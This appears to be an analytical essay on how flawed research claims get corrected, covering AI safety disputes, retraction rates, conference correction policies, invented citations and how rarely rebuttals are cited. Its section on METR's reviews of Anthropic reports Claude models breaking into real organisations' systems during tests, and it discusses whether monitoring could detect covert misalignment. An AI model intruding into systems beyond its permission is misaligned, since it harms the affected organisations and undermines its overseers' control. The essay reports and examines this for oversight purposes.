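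Claims about sparse autoencoders had by then been weakened too. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting a single sparse autoencoder usually makes a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He thought few outsiders realised this, because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. An OpenAI paper of 6 June 2024 had given a figure of about a tenth for GPT-4. Gao, its first author, mostly agreed with Bushnaq. Neel Nanda thought the point was right but that the damage was difficult to convert into compute, and guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful anyway.

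### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In all four cases, outsiders could check the claim because they had the paper and similar models. They can't check a company's claims about its own unreleased models unless the company gives them access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low for the models the company had in July. In February, Anthropic had called this risk "very low". It raised the rating because its models had recently broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026). The report bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment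 is very unlikely.

METR published its review on 20 October, 67 days later. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

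The conclusion therefore still held, but for a reason that will stop applying as models improve. Anthropic had shown the reviewers examples that it left out of the public report. These made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a criticism that someone who had read only the public report could not have made.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions. In its defence, Anthropic can point to the report's limitations section, which says that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

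METR had more access for its second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research too much. Anthropic had said in August that its models had not yet doubled the pace of progress, though it admitted to being less confident about this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

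Outside reviews can also appear much sooner. On 28 October 2025, Anthropic published a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*) together with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had already seen drafts. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed a version dated 11 February and a revised one dated 3 March. When it published its reviews on 12 March, it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second version. A lag measured from public documents leaves out private review, during which reviewers may already have persuaded a company to weaken a claim.

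Preparing for a reviewer can also turn up mistakes. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it noticed some that the scan had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It published the corrected count on 9 September, 41 days after its first report.

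### Eleven dated lags

The table lists these cases with four from the earlier history of forum comments and Distill's discussion. The cases are a convenience sample of well-known disputes whose dates could be found. A "paper-length" qualification is a full paper or report, whoever published it. As with any search of this kind, the lags are upper limits.

| Claim | Published | First public qualification | First paper-length qualification | Authors' response |
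|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for shrinkage in gated autoencoders | 25 April 2024 | Within days | None known | Corrected it in about a week |
| A model needs only 7.8% of its neuron activations | 10 November 2026 | 28 November 2026 (18 days) | Same | None on the forum page |
| CCS finds what a model knows | 7 December 2022 | Late December 2022 (about 3 weeks) | 30 June 2023 (205 days) | Had accepted that other features might fit |
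| Claude broke into real systems in three incidents | 30 July 2026 | 9 September 2026 (41 days) | Same | Found the fourth itself |
| Misalignment risk from Anthropic's models is low | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 (67 days) | Same | Redacted nothing; had listed limitations |
| Adversarial examples are features, not bugs | 6 May 2019 | 6 August 2019 (92 days) | Same | Said they had never meant all of them |
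| Sparse autoencoders keep most of a model's performance | 4 October 2023 | Late April 2024 (about 205 days) | 6 June 2024 (246 days) | Google DeepMind's team agreed to report raw losses |
| Tracing and editing show where a model stores a fact | 10 February 2022 | 30 December 2022 (323 days) | 10 January 2023 (334 days) | No formal reply known |
| One-layer models are sets of skip-trigrams | December 2021 | Early 2023 (about 14 months) | None known | Accepted the example, disputed the reading |
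| Single neurons are poor units for study | 4 October 2023 | November 2025 (about 25 months) | 30 January 2026 (849 days) | Divided; Cammarata changed his mind |
| Exact formula for best-of-*n* divergence | 2 September 2020 | 3 January 2024 (1,218 days) | Same | None known |

The median time to the first public qualification is 92 days. The median time to a paper-length qualification is 246 days, counting the two claims that have none as longer waits than the rest.

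The table includes only claims that somebody criticised, and most are famous enough to attract critics quickly, so neither figure is an estimate for the field. The three claims from 2026 could be included only if the criticism came within months. Without them, the median time to the first qualification rises from 92 days to about 264.

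## Retraction and withdrawal in machine learning, biomedicine and psychology

None of the eleven disputes in that table ended in a retraction. Most of the papers were not in a journal that could have retracted them, and in most cases a journal would probably have considered the fault too small to justify a retraction.

### How a journal retracts a paper

If the invented probe paper had appeared in a journal, the student who found the duplicated test questions would write to the editor. Authors can also report errors in their own papers, and some errors turn out to be the publisher's, according to PKP, which makes software for running journals.

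The editor asks the authors for an explanation and may have an expert rerun the code. If there are signs of misconduct, the editor may also contact the authors' university. The university's inquiry can take many months, and an expression of concern is useful during that time.

The editor then has to choose between a correction and a retraction. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) recommends retraction when there is "clear evidence that the findings are unreliable", even if the cause was an honest mistake. INFORMS's *Post-Publication Corrections & Critiques* gives a rule of thumb from operations research that a change is usually a correction if it leaves the main point intact and a retraction if it alters the main point. The editor would probably publish a correction if the probe still catches 78% of lies without the duplicates, and retract the paper if it does no better than chance.

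Some publishers use different terms for a correction depending on who made the mistake. Cambridge University Press calls the correction of an author's mistake a "corrigendum" and uses "erratum" only for mistakes by the journal or publisher.

Finally, the journal publishes a notice and links the notice and the article to each other. A retracted article normally stays online with a changed title and a watermark. PubMed adds its own links, and the case usually enters the Retraction Watch database. Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for articles, bought that database in 2023 and made it free to use.

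### Retraction rates and delays

Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record at the time. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* counts 46,087 retractions at ten large publishers from 1997 to early 2026, or about 11 for every 10,000 papers they published. The rates and delays vary enormously:

| Publisher | Retractions per 10,000 papers | Median days to retraction |
|---|---|---|
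| Elsevier | 4.0 | 558 |
| ACM | 5.7 | 189 |
| Wiley | 6.2 | 940 |
| Springer Nature | 9.1 | 643 |
| IEEE | 17.7 | 41 |
| PLoS | 26.8 | 1,568 |
| Hindawi | 320.0 | 480 |

The figures above cover all fields. The best guide to biomedicine is PLoS, whose journals mostly publish biology and medicine. It has retracted about 27 papers in every 10,000, after a median of 4.3 years, most often because of concerns about data and duplicated images. PLoS also uses milder measures more than most publishers do. Expressions of concern make up 15% of its entries in the database, and corrections make up 6%.

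A retraction comes at the end of an investigation, and somebody may have raised the problem in public years earlier, so the median of 4.3 years isn't directly comparable with the 92 days to a first public qualification in the safety disputes. The retraction medians also leave out papers that journals ought to retract but haven't yet.

The retraction rates also don't measure how often honest researchers get things wrong. Hindawi's rate is high because Wiley, which bought the company in 2021, investigated it and retracted thousands of its papers in 2022 and 2023. More than three-quarters of Hindawi's retractions cite concerns about peer review.

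### Failed replications in psychology

Psychologists have cast doubt on many published results without retracting them. In 2015, a large group called the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did.

A failed replication alone seldom meets COPE's standard for retraction. The second study might have missed a real effect by chance, or its participants or procedure might have differed in a way that changed the result. Even if the original result was a fluke, its authors may have reported it accurately.

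In 2010, Dana Carney and two colleagues reported that "power posing", or holding expansive postures for a couple of minutes, changed people's hormone levels and made them more willing to take risks. Their study had 42 participants. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people and in 2015 reported that they found neither effect, though participants did say they felt more powerful. In 2016, Carney wrote on her web page that she no longer believed the effect was real, but the journal didn't retract the paper.

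Retractions in psychology have more often followed fraud. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who invented data, has had more than 50 papers retracted. A measure of correction in psychology based on retractions would therefore include Stapel's case but miss power posing, which is much more like the disputes in AI safety.

### What conferences can do after acceptance

The large machine learning conferences have no editorial board to correct or remove a paper after publication. Schaeffer and colleagues add that authors cannot attach errata themselves and rarely withdraw accepted work, even when they admit a mistake. The conferences' current rules are mostly consistent with this.

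NeurIPS (2026) can investigate breaches of its ethics code at any time, including after publication, and penalties can include "revoking the paper's publication status". This penalty seems very similar to retraction, but the code mainly covers matters such as privacy, consent and harmful uses of research.

NeurIPS handles cheating under a separate policy, *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024). The program chairs investigate and recommend a sanction, the board votes on it, and the accused can appeal. The listed sanctions range from a warning to a permanent ban. They don't include retraction or correction, although the board can take other action. The policy defines falsification as intentional. Neither document has an obvious procedure for an honest bug that somebody finds a year later.

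ICML lets authors revise their papers for a short time after the conference, and the latest version at the deadline goes into the official proceedings. An author who learns of a mistake from someone at the conference can correct it before the proceedings are published, but isn't required to.

Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), which publishes those proceedings, also lets people propose corrections after publication. It keeps the files of its volumes on GitHub, and on the page for one volume, PMLR (2023) invites anyone to propose a fix and explain it. In May 2026, the GitHub user aterenin (2026) did this for a 2021 paper about a statistical method for making predictions on networks. A table in the paper gave the wrong name for its measure of error, and every value was too small by a factor of √75, or about 8.7. The mistake affected the new method and its competitors equally,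 so the comparison between them still held. The proposed version corrects the table and adds a paragraph headed "Erratum". Schaeffer and colleagues are therefore not quite right that authors have no way to attach an erratum, at least for conferences that publish with PMLR, though probably few people know about this option.

In late 2025, ICLR planned to use software to find papers still under review that contained a lot of machine-written text. It would act only if one of the researchers overseeing the reviews found concrete evidence of a violation (ICLR, 2025).

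*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that many of the same researchers write for, has much fuller rules. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow the editors to retract a paper whose findings are wrong, whether through misconduct or honest error. Authors can also ask for a retraction by submitting a statement, which the editors check with all the co-authors. In both cases the paper stays online, marked as retracted.

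For smaller problems, TMLR lets authors revise a published paper with the editors' approval, and they should list significant changes in a final section called "Post-Publication Changes". The editors also post a public comment describing what changed, and every earlier version stays visible.

TMLR does all this on OpenReview, which the big conferences also use, so the software doesn't prevent them from doing the same. Staff turnover is a more likely reason. TMLR's editors-in-chief serve for up to five years and its other editors for two, whereas a conference appoints new program chairs each year. The people who accepted a conference paper have usually finished their work by the time somebody finds a mistake in it.

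### The ACL Anthology and IEEE

Language-technology conferences show that a lasting archive can do what temporary committees can't. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) keeps its conference papers in the ACL Anthology, whose staff process corrections to papers from any year. *Requesting Corrections* (2025) describes four kinds:

- An erratum is a short note that people read alongside the original paper.
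- A revision is a corrected paper that people can read instead of the original. Its authors supply a short summary of the changes, which appears on the paper's page.
- A retraction is for serious errors that drastically affect the findings and can't be repaired. Every page of the PDF gets a "RETRACTED" watermark, and the title and abstract appear in struck-out text.
- A removal takes the paper offline altogether. The Anthology does this only in rare cases such as plagiarism or fraud.

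Authors request an erratum or a revision publicly on GitHub, with the new PDF attached. The staff aim to process requests within four weeks but don't promise to. In both cases the original stays available, and the paper's page shows that a correction exists. For a retracted paper, the Anthology also stops supplying the ready-made reference that authors paste into their bibliographies, which should make careless citations a little less likely.

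This works well for people who visit the Anthology, but the staff can't control how search engines handle a correction, and the PDFs of complete conference volumes still contain the uncorrected papers.

Attitudes to retraction may also have softened. SemDial, a workshop series on dialogue, hosts what seems to be an older version of *Requesting Corrections*. That version calls retraction "a drastic measure that may have legal repercussions" and advises avoiding it whenever possible. The 2025 version has no such warning.

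Steve Haroz, a visualization researcher, had a very different experience with IEEE, the engineering society. A few months after he and Robert Kosara published a workshop paper about threats to the validity of research, a colleague noticed two mistakes in it. A 5% false positive rate means that about one in 20 studies *of non-existent effects* will seem to find one, but the paper said it means that one in 20 studies reports an effect that doesn't exist. Several decimal points were also wrong, so that 0.01 appeared as 0.1 and 0.05 as 0.5.

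The first mistake can make a big difference. Suppose 100 studies each look for a different effect, and 80 of the effects are real. A 5% false positive rate would produce about one false finding among the other 20 studies, but the printed sentence implies five.

The authors immediately corrected the copy they had posted elsewhere and asked the workshop's organisers to correct the official one. The organisers had never had such a request and took a couple of months to find out what to do. IEEE first suggested that an addendum might be possible, then refused because conference proceedings are a "snapshot" of what people received at the event and have no later issue in which to print a correction. It told the authors they could submit a corrected paper to another conference or journal, but it requires a new version to contain substantial new material, and a few corrected decimals would be unlikely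 to qualify.

A commenter under Haroz's post searched IEEE's library and found that it publishes errata for its journals. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* counts 10,094 retractions by IEEE, nearly all of conference papers, and 9,526 of the notices give little or no information about the reason. Another commenter reported that IEEE conference papers made up 36% of the retractions then tagged as psychology in the Retraction Watch database, so a simple count of psychology retractions would have depended heavily on one engineering publisher.

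The other big computing society, ACM, has retracted far fewer papers. Of its 354 retractions, 347 date from a single quarter of 2021, when it retracted two whole conference proceedings, mostly over compromised peer review. It has retracted no papers for plagiarism. ACM calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high", which seems a likelier reason for this than a lack of plagiarism in computing.

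### Invented references in accepted papers

In January 2026, conferences had to decide what to do about papers that cited works that don't exist, a fault that was easy to prove. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, had checked more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, and at least 53 of them contained such citations (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). That is about 1% of the 5,290 papers the conference accepted, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Language models had apparently made up some references entirely and garbled others, for instance by adding imaginary co-authors to a real paper.

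The NeurIPS board replied that such references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a language model a rough description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The board didn't say it would correct or retract anything, but The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reported that both NeurIPS and ICLR regard invented citations as grounds for rejection or retraction.

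In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica argued that the board had missed the point. She said that authors cite earlier work as evidence, so conferences should treat an invented reference like a made-up experimental result. She accepted that honest accidents happen. One friend had asked a model to tidy up a correct list of references just before a deadline, and it had added a non-existent paper with the friend as a co-author. But she thought researchers in this field know that models do this and should check. She cared less about whether NeurIPS corrected or retracted the 2025 papers than about whether it made clear that it wouldn't tolerate invented references in future.

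The ACL conference was stricter later that year. During final checks on papers already accepted for 2026, it found more than 100 with non-existent references. Software flagged the references, and senior organisers confirmed each one by hand. ACL rejected the papers, although some authors might already have booked travel, and the association's executive decided that any resubmissions would have to go through the normal process.

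Invented references had also appeared in ACL's earlier proceedings. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences and their workshops. They found such references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, including 86 from ACL 2025. These are minimum figures, because the search concentrated on references that mentioned arXiv or the ACL's own venues. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties, since authors can copy a false reference in good faith from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

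ACL could decline to publish the 2026 papers, but the NeurIPS papers and the 86 from ACL 2025 were already published. This fits the pattern with OpenReview comments, which seem to have more effect while a decision is still pending.

The episode also shows that conferences find it easiest to police faults such as nonexistent references, which anyone can check definitively. But a paper with a false reference may still have a sound main claim, and checking references won't reveal whether a paper greatly overstates what its experiments show. No conference has software that can detect such overstatement reliably enough to reject a paper over it.

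### Withdrawals on arXiv

With arXiv's help, Rao and colleagues collected every paper withdrawn from the site up to 19 September 2024, more than 14,000 in all. They used GPT-4 to sort the authors' explanations into ten categories, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 1,620.

Critical errors were the most common reason for withdrawal from arXiv, with 6,018 cases. Many were mistakes or gaps in proofs, and others included faulty experiments and wrong calculations. Another 3,143 papers were incomplete, and 2,843 had become part of another publication. Only 136 cases involved plagiarism, so withdrawal from arXiv is a much weaker sign of misconduct than a journal retraction.

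The withdrawal rate in arXiv's machine learning category was 1.3%, compared with 4.7% in combinatorics and 8.0% in differential geometry. But machine learning's rate was still higher than that of arXiv as a whole, where 14,000 of about 2.5 million papers, or less than 0.6%, were withdrawn.

It is tempting to conclude from the comparison with geometry that machine learning papers contain fewer serious errors, but the rate depends on three things:

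share withdrawn for errors = share seriously wrong × share of those found out × share of those withdrawn

If about 40% of machine learning withdrawals are for critical errors, as on arXiv overall, then authors withdraw about 0.5% of papers in the category for this reason. Very different situations would produce that figure:

| Explanation | Seriously wrong | Found out | Withdrawn once found out | Result |
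|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | 1% | 50% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Weak norms | 5% | 50% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Errors hard to prove | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% |

The numbers in the table are invented, but there is some evidence about each row. The first seems the least likely, since an AI checker reported potentially substantive mistakes in 24% to 36% of the machine learning papers it read, depending on the venue. The second fits Schaeffer and colleagues' view that withdrawal is culturally abnormal in the field. But Rao and colleagues found that the mix of reasons was similar across the subjects with the most withdrawals. If machine learning researchers were especially reluctant to withdraw papers over errors, errors would probably make up a smaller share of withdrawals there than in other subjects.

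The third explanation probably accounts for a lot of the gap. If a geometry paper has only one theorem, a hole in the proof can leave nothing worth keeping, and the author will usually recognise this once somebody points it out. A machine learning paper may report ten experiments, and a bug in one still leaves the other nine. Critics may never persuade authors that they have overstated an interpretation. Machine learning papers are also newer on average, so people have had less time to find their errors.

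Rao and colleagues count withdrawals by arXiv subject category, and AI safety isn't one, so their counts don't show how many safety preprints authors have withdrawn. At the machine learning rate, authors would have withdrawn about 13 in every 1,000 safety preprints, perhaps five of them for critical errors.

The earlier versions of a withdrawn arXiv paper stay online. arXiv puts the withdrawal banner on their web pages but not on the PDFs, so someone who follows a direct link to the file, or saved it earlier, sees no notice of the withdrawal. A withdrawal also may not be final. One paper in the collection has both its third and its fifth version marked as withdrawn, so its authors presumably restored it in between.

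### Whether to leave flawed papers in place

The best argument against retracting more machine learning papers is that most of their weak claims are overstated rather than baseless. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated autoencoders still worked after the team corrected the formula for shrinkage. Meng and colleagues' edits still changed a model's answers after Hase and colleagues showed that a successful edit doesn't reveal where the model stores a fact. Retracting either paper would also have discredited results that hold up.

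Critics need the original paper too. Nakkiran's comment on adversarial examples makes little sense without the paper it responds to. Journals also sometimes retract papers wrongly. The Retraction Watch database lists 98 reinstatements at the ten publishers, 86 of them at Elsevier.

Many people also take a retraction as a sign of misconduct, and they have some reason to, since 31% of the retractions at the ten publishers cite plagiarism. According to COPE's guidelines, which JSR's *Procedures for Issuing Errata and Retractions* quotes, the main purpose of a retraction is to correct the literature "rather than to punish the authors". But an honest researcher who asks for a retraction gets the same label as a plagiarist. Lu, Jin and colleagues found that citations to scientists' earlier work didn't fall when the scientists had reported the error themselves, but an author deciding whether to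 report an error may not know that.

The case for retraction is strongest when a paper's central claim fails. Schaeffer and colleagues cite "Privacy for Free", which won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML in 2022. "Privacy for Free" claimed that condensing a dataset into a small artificial one lets people train useful models while protecting the privacy of those in the data. Carlini and colleagues replied the same year that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, and that a standard method beat it. They also pointed out that the proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion. If they are right, little of the main claim is left, and a reader who sees only the paper and its award would be badly misled.

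Such cases seem to be a minority, and a conference that could only retract papers would have no good way to handle the rest. Haroz looked into retracting his paper because IEEE wouldn't correct a few misplaced decimals, and he called retraction "the sledgehammer option". TMLR and the ACL Anthology can leave a paper in place and tell readers what is wrong with it, which would have suited nearly all of the eleven disputes better than retracting the paper or doing nothing.

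## Why corrections reach fewer readers than the original claims

A correction notice on a paper reaches only people who open the paper after the notice goes up. Many readers came across the claim elsewhere or saved a copy earlier. Researchers in other fields have mostly counted citations to find out how many of these readers learn of a correction.

### Citations after a rebuttal

In 2011, Jeannette Banobi and colleagues at the University of Washington studied seven fisheries papers from *Science* and *Nature* that other scientists had rebutted. The seven papers had 2,982 citations and their 24 rebuttals had 323, according to F1000's *Rebut this*. An original averaged 17 times as many citations a year as a rebuttal. Only 5% of citations to the originals were critical, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011), and scientists cited the originals just as often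 after the rebuttals came out. Authors who cited a rebuttal were generally neutral about the original, while those who didn't cite one accepted it uncritically. Some authors cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the paper it attacked, and Banobi's team had to add a category for them.

Seven papers is a small sample, and a rebuttal may itself be wrong. Psychology gives a better test, because some replications there were far larger than the original studies. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) tracked citations of five studies that four such replications had contradicted. The most famous was a 1998 experiment on "ego depletion", the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply. The experiment had 67 participants and reported a very large effect. A 2016 replication tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and found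 almost no effect.

The team read 604 articles that cited one of the originals shortly before or in the years after its replication. Before the ego-depletion replication, 79% of the citing articles were favourable to the 1998 study. Afterwards 77% were, and only about one in five cited the replication. Citations changed somewhat more for a 1988 study on whether smiling makes things seem funnier. The share of favourable articles fell from 88% to 78%, and the share that mentioned the replication rose from 13% in 2017 to 41% in 2019.

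Other studies cover more papers in less depth. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose replications came out in 2015. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* found little change in citations after 95 replications. Both sets of replications seem to come from the same project, so the two results probably aren't independent. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) covered 228 papers that had failed to replicate.

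*Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) covers all 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020, most of which challenge a paper in the same journal. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 3,000 critical letters, which are short papers disputing an earlier one, from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and a group of physics journals. It compares each criticised paper with a similar one that nobody had criticised.

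| Study | Citing works that also cite the correction | Citations of the original afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwicke and colleagues, two best-known cases | 18% and 41% in 2019 | Rose from 191 to 199 a year; fell from 56 to 41 |
| Von Hippel | Under 3% | 5% to 9% lower than after a successful replication, which could be chance |
| *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* | — | 14% lower on average |
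| Ankel-Peters and colleagues | 20% in three leading journals | No visible change |
| Chen and colleagues | 10% to 15% at first, then falling | No clear change |

The 14% decline is the best evidence that scientists react, but it is still a small response to a failed replication. The decline grew over time, which may be why von Hippel, with fewer years of data, found less. Ankel-Peters and colleagues also checked whether minor quibbles were hiding a response to serious criticism, and found the same pattern when they kept only the comments that they or the authors involved thought later work should cite.

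### Two machine learning papers

Comments that dispute a paper can be cited far less than the paper itself. Nobody seems to have studied this gap across machine learning, but Schaeffer and colleagues give two examples. Nakkiran's comment on adversarial examples has 2% of the citations of the paper it disputed. In economics, comments averaged 7 citations a year, about 9% of the 74 averaged by the papers they criticised.

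Doc2Vec has nearly 14,000 citations, but for years there was no critique of it that a citation index could count. The criticism was scattered across web comments until two researchers, Raff and Farris, pieced it together in 2023. A citation index can't show how many of the people who cited the paper had seen those comments.

### What a citation ratio leaves out

The 2% doesn't mean that 98% of readers were misled. Distill's six comments have separate citations, so citing the whole discussion or one of the other five comments doesn't add to Nakkiran's count. People also cite a paper for parts that nobody disputes. Many people who cite Doc2Vec presumably just used the method, and it may have worked well enough for them regardless of what happened in the original experiments.

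This effect was large for one of the disputed fisheries papers, published by Boris Worm and colleagues in 2006. The paper was mainly about ocean biodiversity but became known for its projection that all fisheries would collapse by 2048. Branch (2013) read 664 papers that cited it for *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper* and found that only 73 (11%) mentioned the projection.

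A correction can also work without showing up in the citation ratio. A commenter under The Scholarly Kitchen's post wrote that scientists in the commenter's field stop citing a discredited paper, and then have no reason to cite the rebuttal. Hardwicke and colleagues similarly point out that researchers who accept a failed replication may leave the topic, so that those who still believe the original finding write most of the later papers.

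Suppose the invented probe paper is cited 200 times and a critique of it 10 times, a ratio of 5%. Of the 200 citing papers, 60 came out before the critique, and another 40 cite only the undisputed claim about middle layers. The remaining 100 rely on the claim that the probe catches 96% of lies. Ten of these cite the critique, and 15 more mention the duplicated questions without citing it. So 25% of the papers that should have mentioned the problem did, five times the raw ratio, while the other 75 repeated the wrong number without a warning.

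### The correction goes to different people

Researchers usually announce a result in several places at once, such as arXiv, a forum, social media and a company website. A critic writes later and often in only one place. Chen and colleagues found that critical letters got considerably fewer tweets and news mentions than the papers they criticised. Papers that cited both a letter and the original tended to be modestly closer in topic to the original than other papers citing it. In *Nature*, the average paper citing both was closer in topic to the original than 59% of all papers citing the original, where 50% would mean no tendency.

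The contrast is sharper in the psychology data. The big ego-depletion replication took its procedure from a 2014 study that had only 36 citations by the end of 2019. More than 88% of the later articles citing that study also cited the replication, compared with about 20% of those citing the famous 1998 experiment. The 1998 experiment had a much wider readership, while most people who cited the 2014 study were presumably specialists, who could hardly miss a replication that used its method.

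Branch found the same pattern in citations of the 2048 projection. The projection appeared in 28% of citing papers with a single author but 2% of those with ten or more, perhaps because a large team is more likely to include somebody who knows about the dispute. Papers in journals from distant fields such as business, religion and nutrition often repeated it. Worm and his co-authors mentioned the projection in only one of the 55 later papers in which they cited their own work.

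Hearing about a correction doesn't always change a reader's mind. Of the 43 articles that cited both the 1998 experiment and its replication, 24 (56%) still cited the experiment favourably, compared with 77% of all articles that cited it. Some of the authors who cited both may have been more sceptical to begin with. Across all the cases Hardwicke and colleagues studied, about half of the authors who knew of a replication but still cited the original favourably didn't explain why they discounted the replication. Publicising corrections better would therefore probably help, but less than the co-citation figures suggest.

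### Press releases and headlines

Journalists want something new and striking, and press officers write for journalists. References to 2048 or mid-century appeared about 0.8 times per 1,000 words in Worm's paper, 2.1 times in the press release, and 3.2 times in the sentences where other scientists cited the paper. Branch takes this as some evidence that the press release changed what scientists cited the paper for.

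The correction didn't get a headline like that. In 2009, Worm and many of his critics published a joint paper in which they expected fish stocks to rebuild in five of ten well-studied ecosystems. A year later, a news report still announced "Fish stocks eaten to extinction by 2050". Banobi's team complained that the report had the year wrong and mentioned neither the joint paper nor any of 11 rebuttals.

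But publicity also attracts criticism: Chen and colleagues found that papers with many citations and much social media attention were more likely to receive a critical letter. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that journals retracted articles with such attention sooner, but that those articles also received more citations after retraction. Some of these citations may discuss the retraction.

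A correction may spread further when the original claim is widely known. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) used citation and social media data to test a prediction from models of how scientists share news, that a retraction should travel further when more people know the claim, because it matters only to them. The results supported the prediction. If the same holds in AI safety, corrections may fail most often for moderately known claims that readers half remember, which also attract the fewest critics.

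No one seems to have counted how many press reports cover AI safety announcements and how many cover their later qualifications. One blogger was late to notice METR's update on its productivity experiment, which hints that the gap could be large.

### Search results and missing links

The original fisheries papers had an average of 426 citations, and the rebuttals had about 13. A search engine that favours heavily cited papers will therefore list the original first, and readers who cite what they find will widen the gap. The evidence that this happens is thin. In 2011, a commenter at The Scholarly Kitchen did a single web search for the 2050 headline and found many well-known outlets repeating the story, a rebuttal from the fishing industry, and nothing about the authors withdrawing the claim. Von Hippel still thought the problem serious enough to ask search engines to give replications higher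 priority.

AI systems that search the literature could also miss corrections. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a hypothetical system asked to propose ways to improve people's self-control. If it retrieves only papers from before the replication, it finds the original ego-depletion claim, many follow-up experiments and approving reviews, which together form a body of evidence that is consistent but misleading.

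A reader who finds the original study still needs a link from it to the correction. Hardwicke and colleagues note that the 2015 report on the psychology replications didn't cite the original studies, so a reader who looked up one of those studies in a citation index wouldn't have found the report among the papers citing it. This probably explains part of von Hippel's figure of under 3%.

Banobi and colleagues concluded that publishers urgently needed to link rebuttals prominently to the original papers, according to *Is science failing to self-police?* (2011). Such links may help less than the researchers hoped. PubMed already has them, yet only about 10% of papers citing a criticised article in *Nature*, *Science* or *PNAS* also cited the critical letter. Authors who copy a reference from another paper's bibliography never open the page with the link.

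### Little credit for critics

A critic who expects no reward has little reason to turn a comment into something that more people will read. All the editors of the *American Economic Review* since 1985 answered a short survey by Ankel-Peters and colleagues. Orley Ashenfelter thought that comments don't earn the same "points" towards tenure as other publications. Robert Moffitt suspected that many economists would rather write a new paper that criticises the old one, perhaps only implicitly, than spend months arguing with its authors. That may be sensible for the economist, but readers can very easily miss an implicit criticism.

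Comments fell from more than 10% of the journal's papers in the 1980s to 2% to 3% recently. Credit may not fully explain the decline. Ben Bernanke suggested that authors now expand their comments into regular papers, and Pinelopi Goldberg suggested that longer and more rigorous papers leave less to criticize.

In machine learning, Schaeffer and colleagues report that Andreas Kirsch sent a critical paper to TMLR because that journal explicitly invites reproducibility studies. Even there, Kirsch had to push back hard against reviewers who didn't much care about the work in question. Critics can win recognition if their target is big enough, but someone who finds one badly tuned baseline can't expect it. One award-winning 2021 paper re-examined more than 16 prominent publications in reinforcement learning and concluded that many of the new algorithms weren't the improvements people had thought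 they were.

### Redwood's classifier and contrast-consistent search

The audiences for a claim and its correction can be compared directly in the case of Redwood's injury classifier, because Redwood published both the claim and its main qualification as LessWrong posts. The posts scored 142 and 143 points, so the correction did as well as the claim by this measure.

Points measure approval, not readership, and forum users may have voted for the update because they admired its candour. Points also come only from people who use the forum. Citation counts can't show whether the early or the toned-down abstract reached more readers, because citations of both versions of the paper go into one total.

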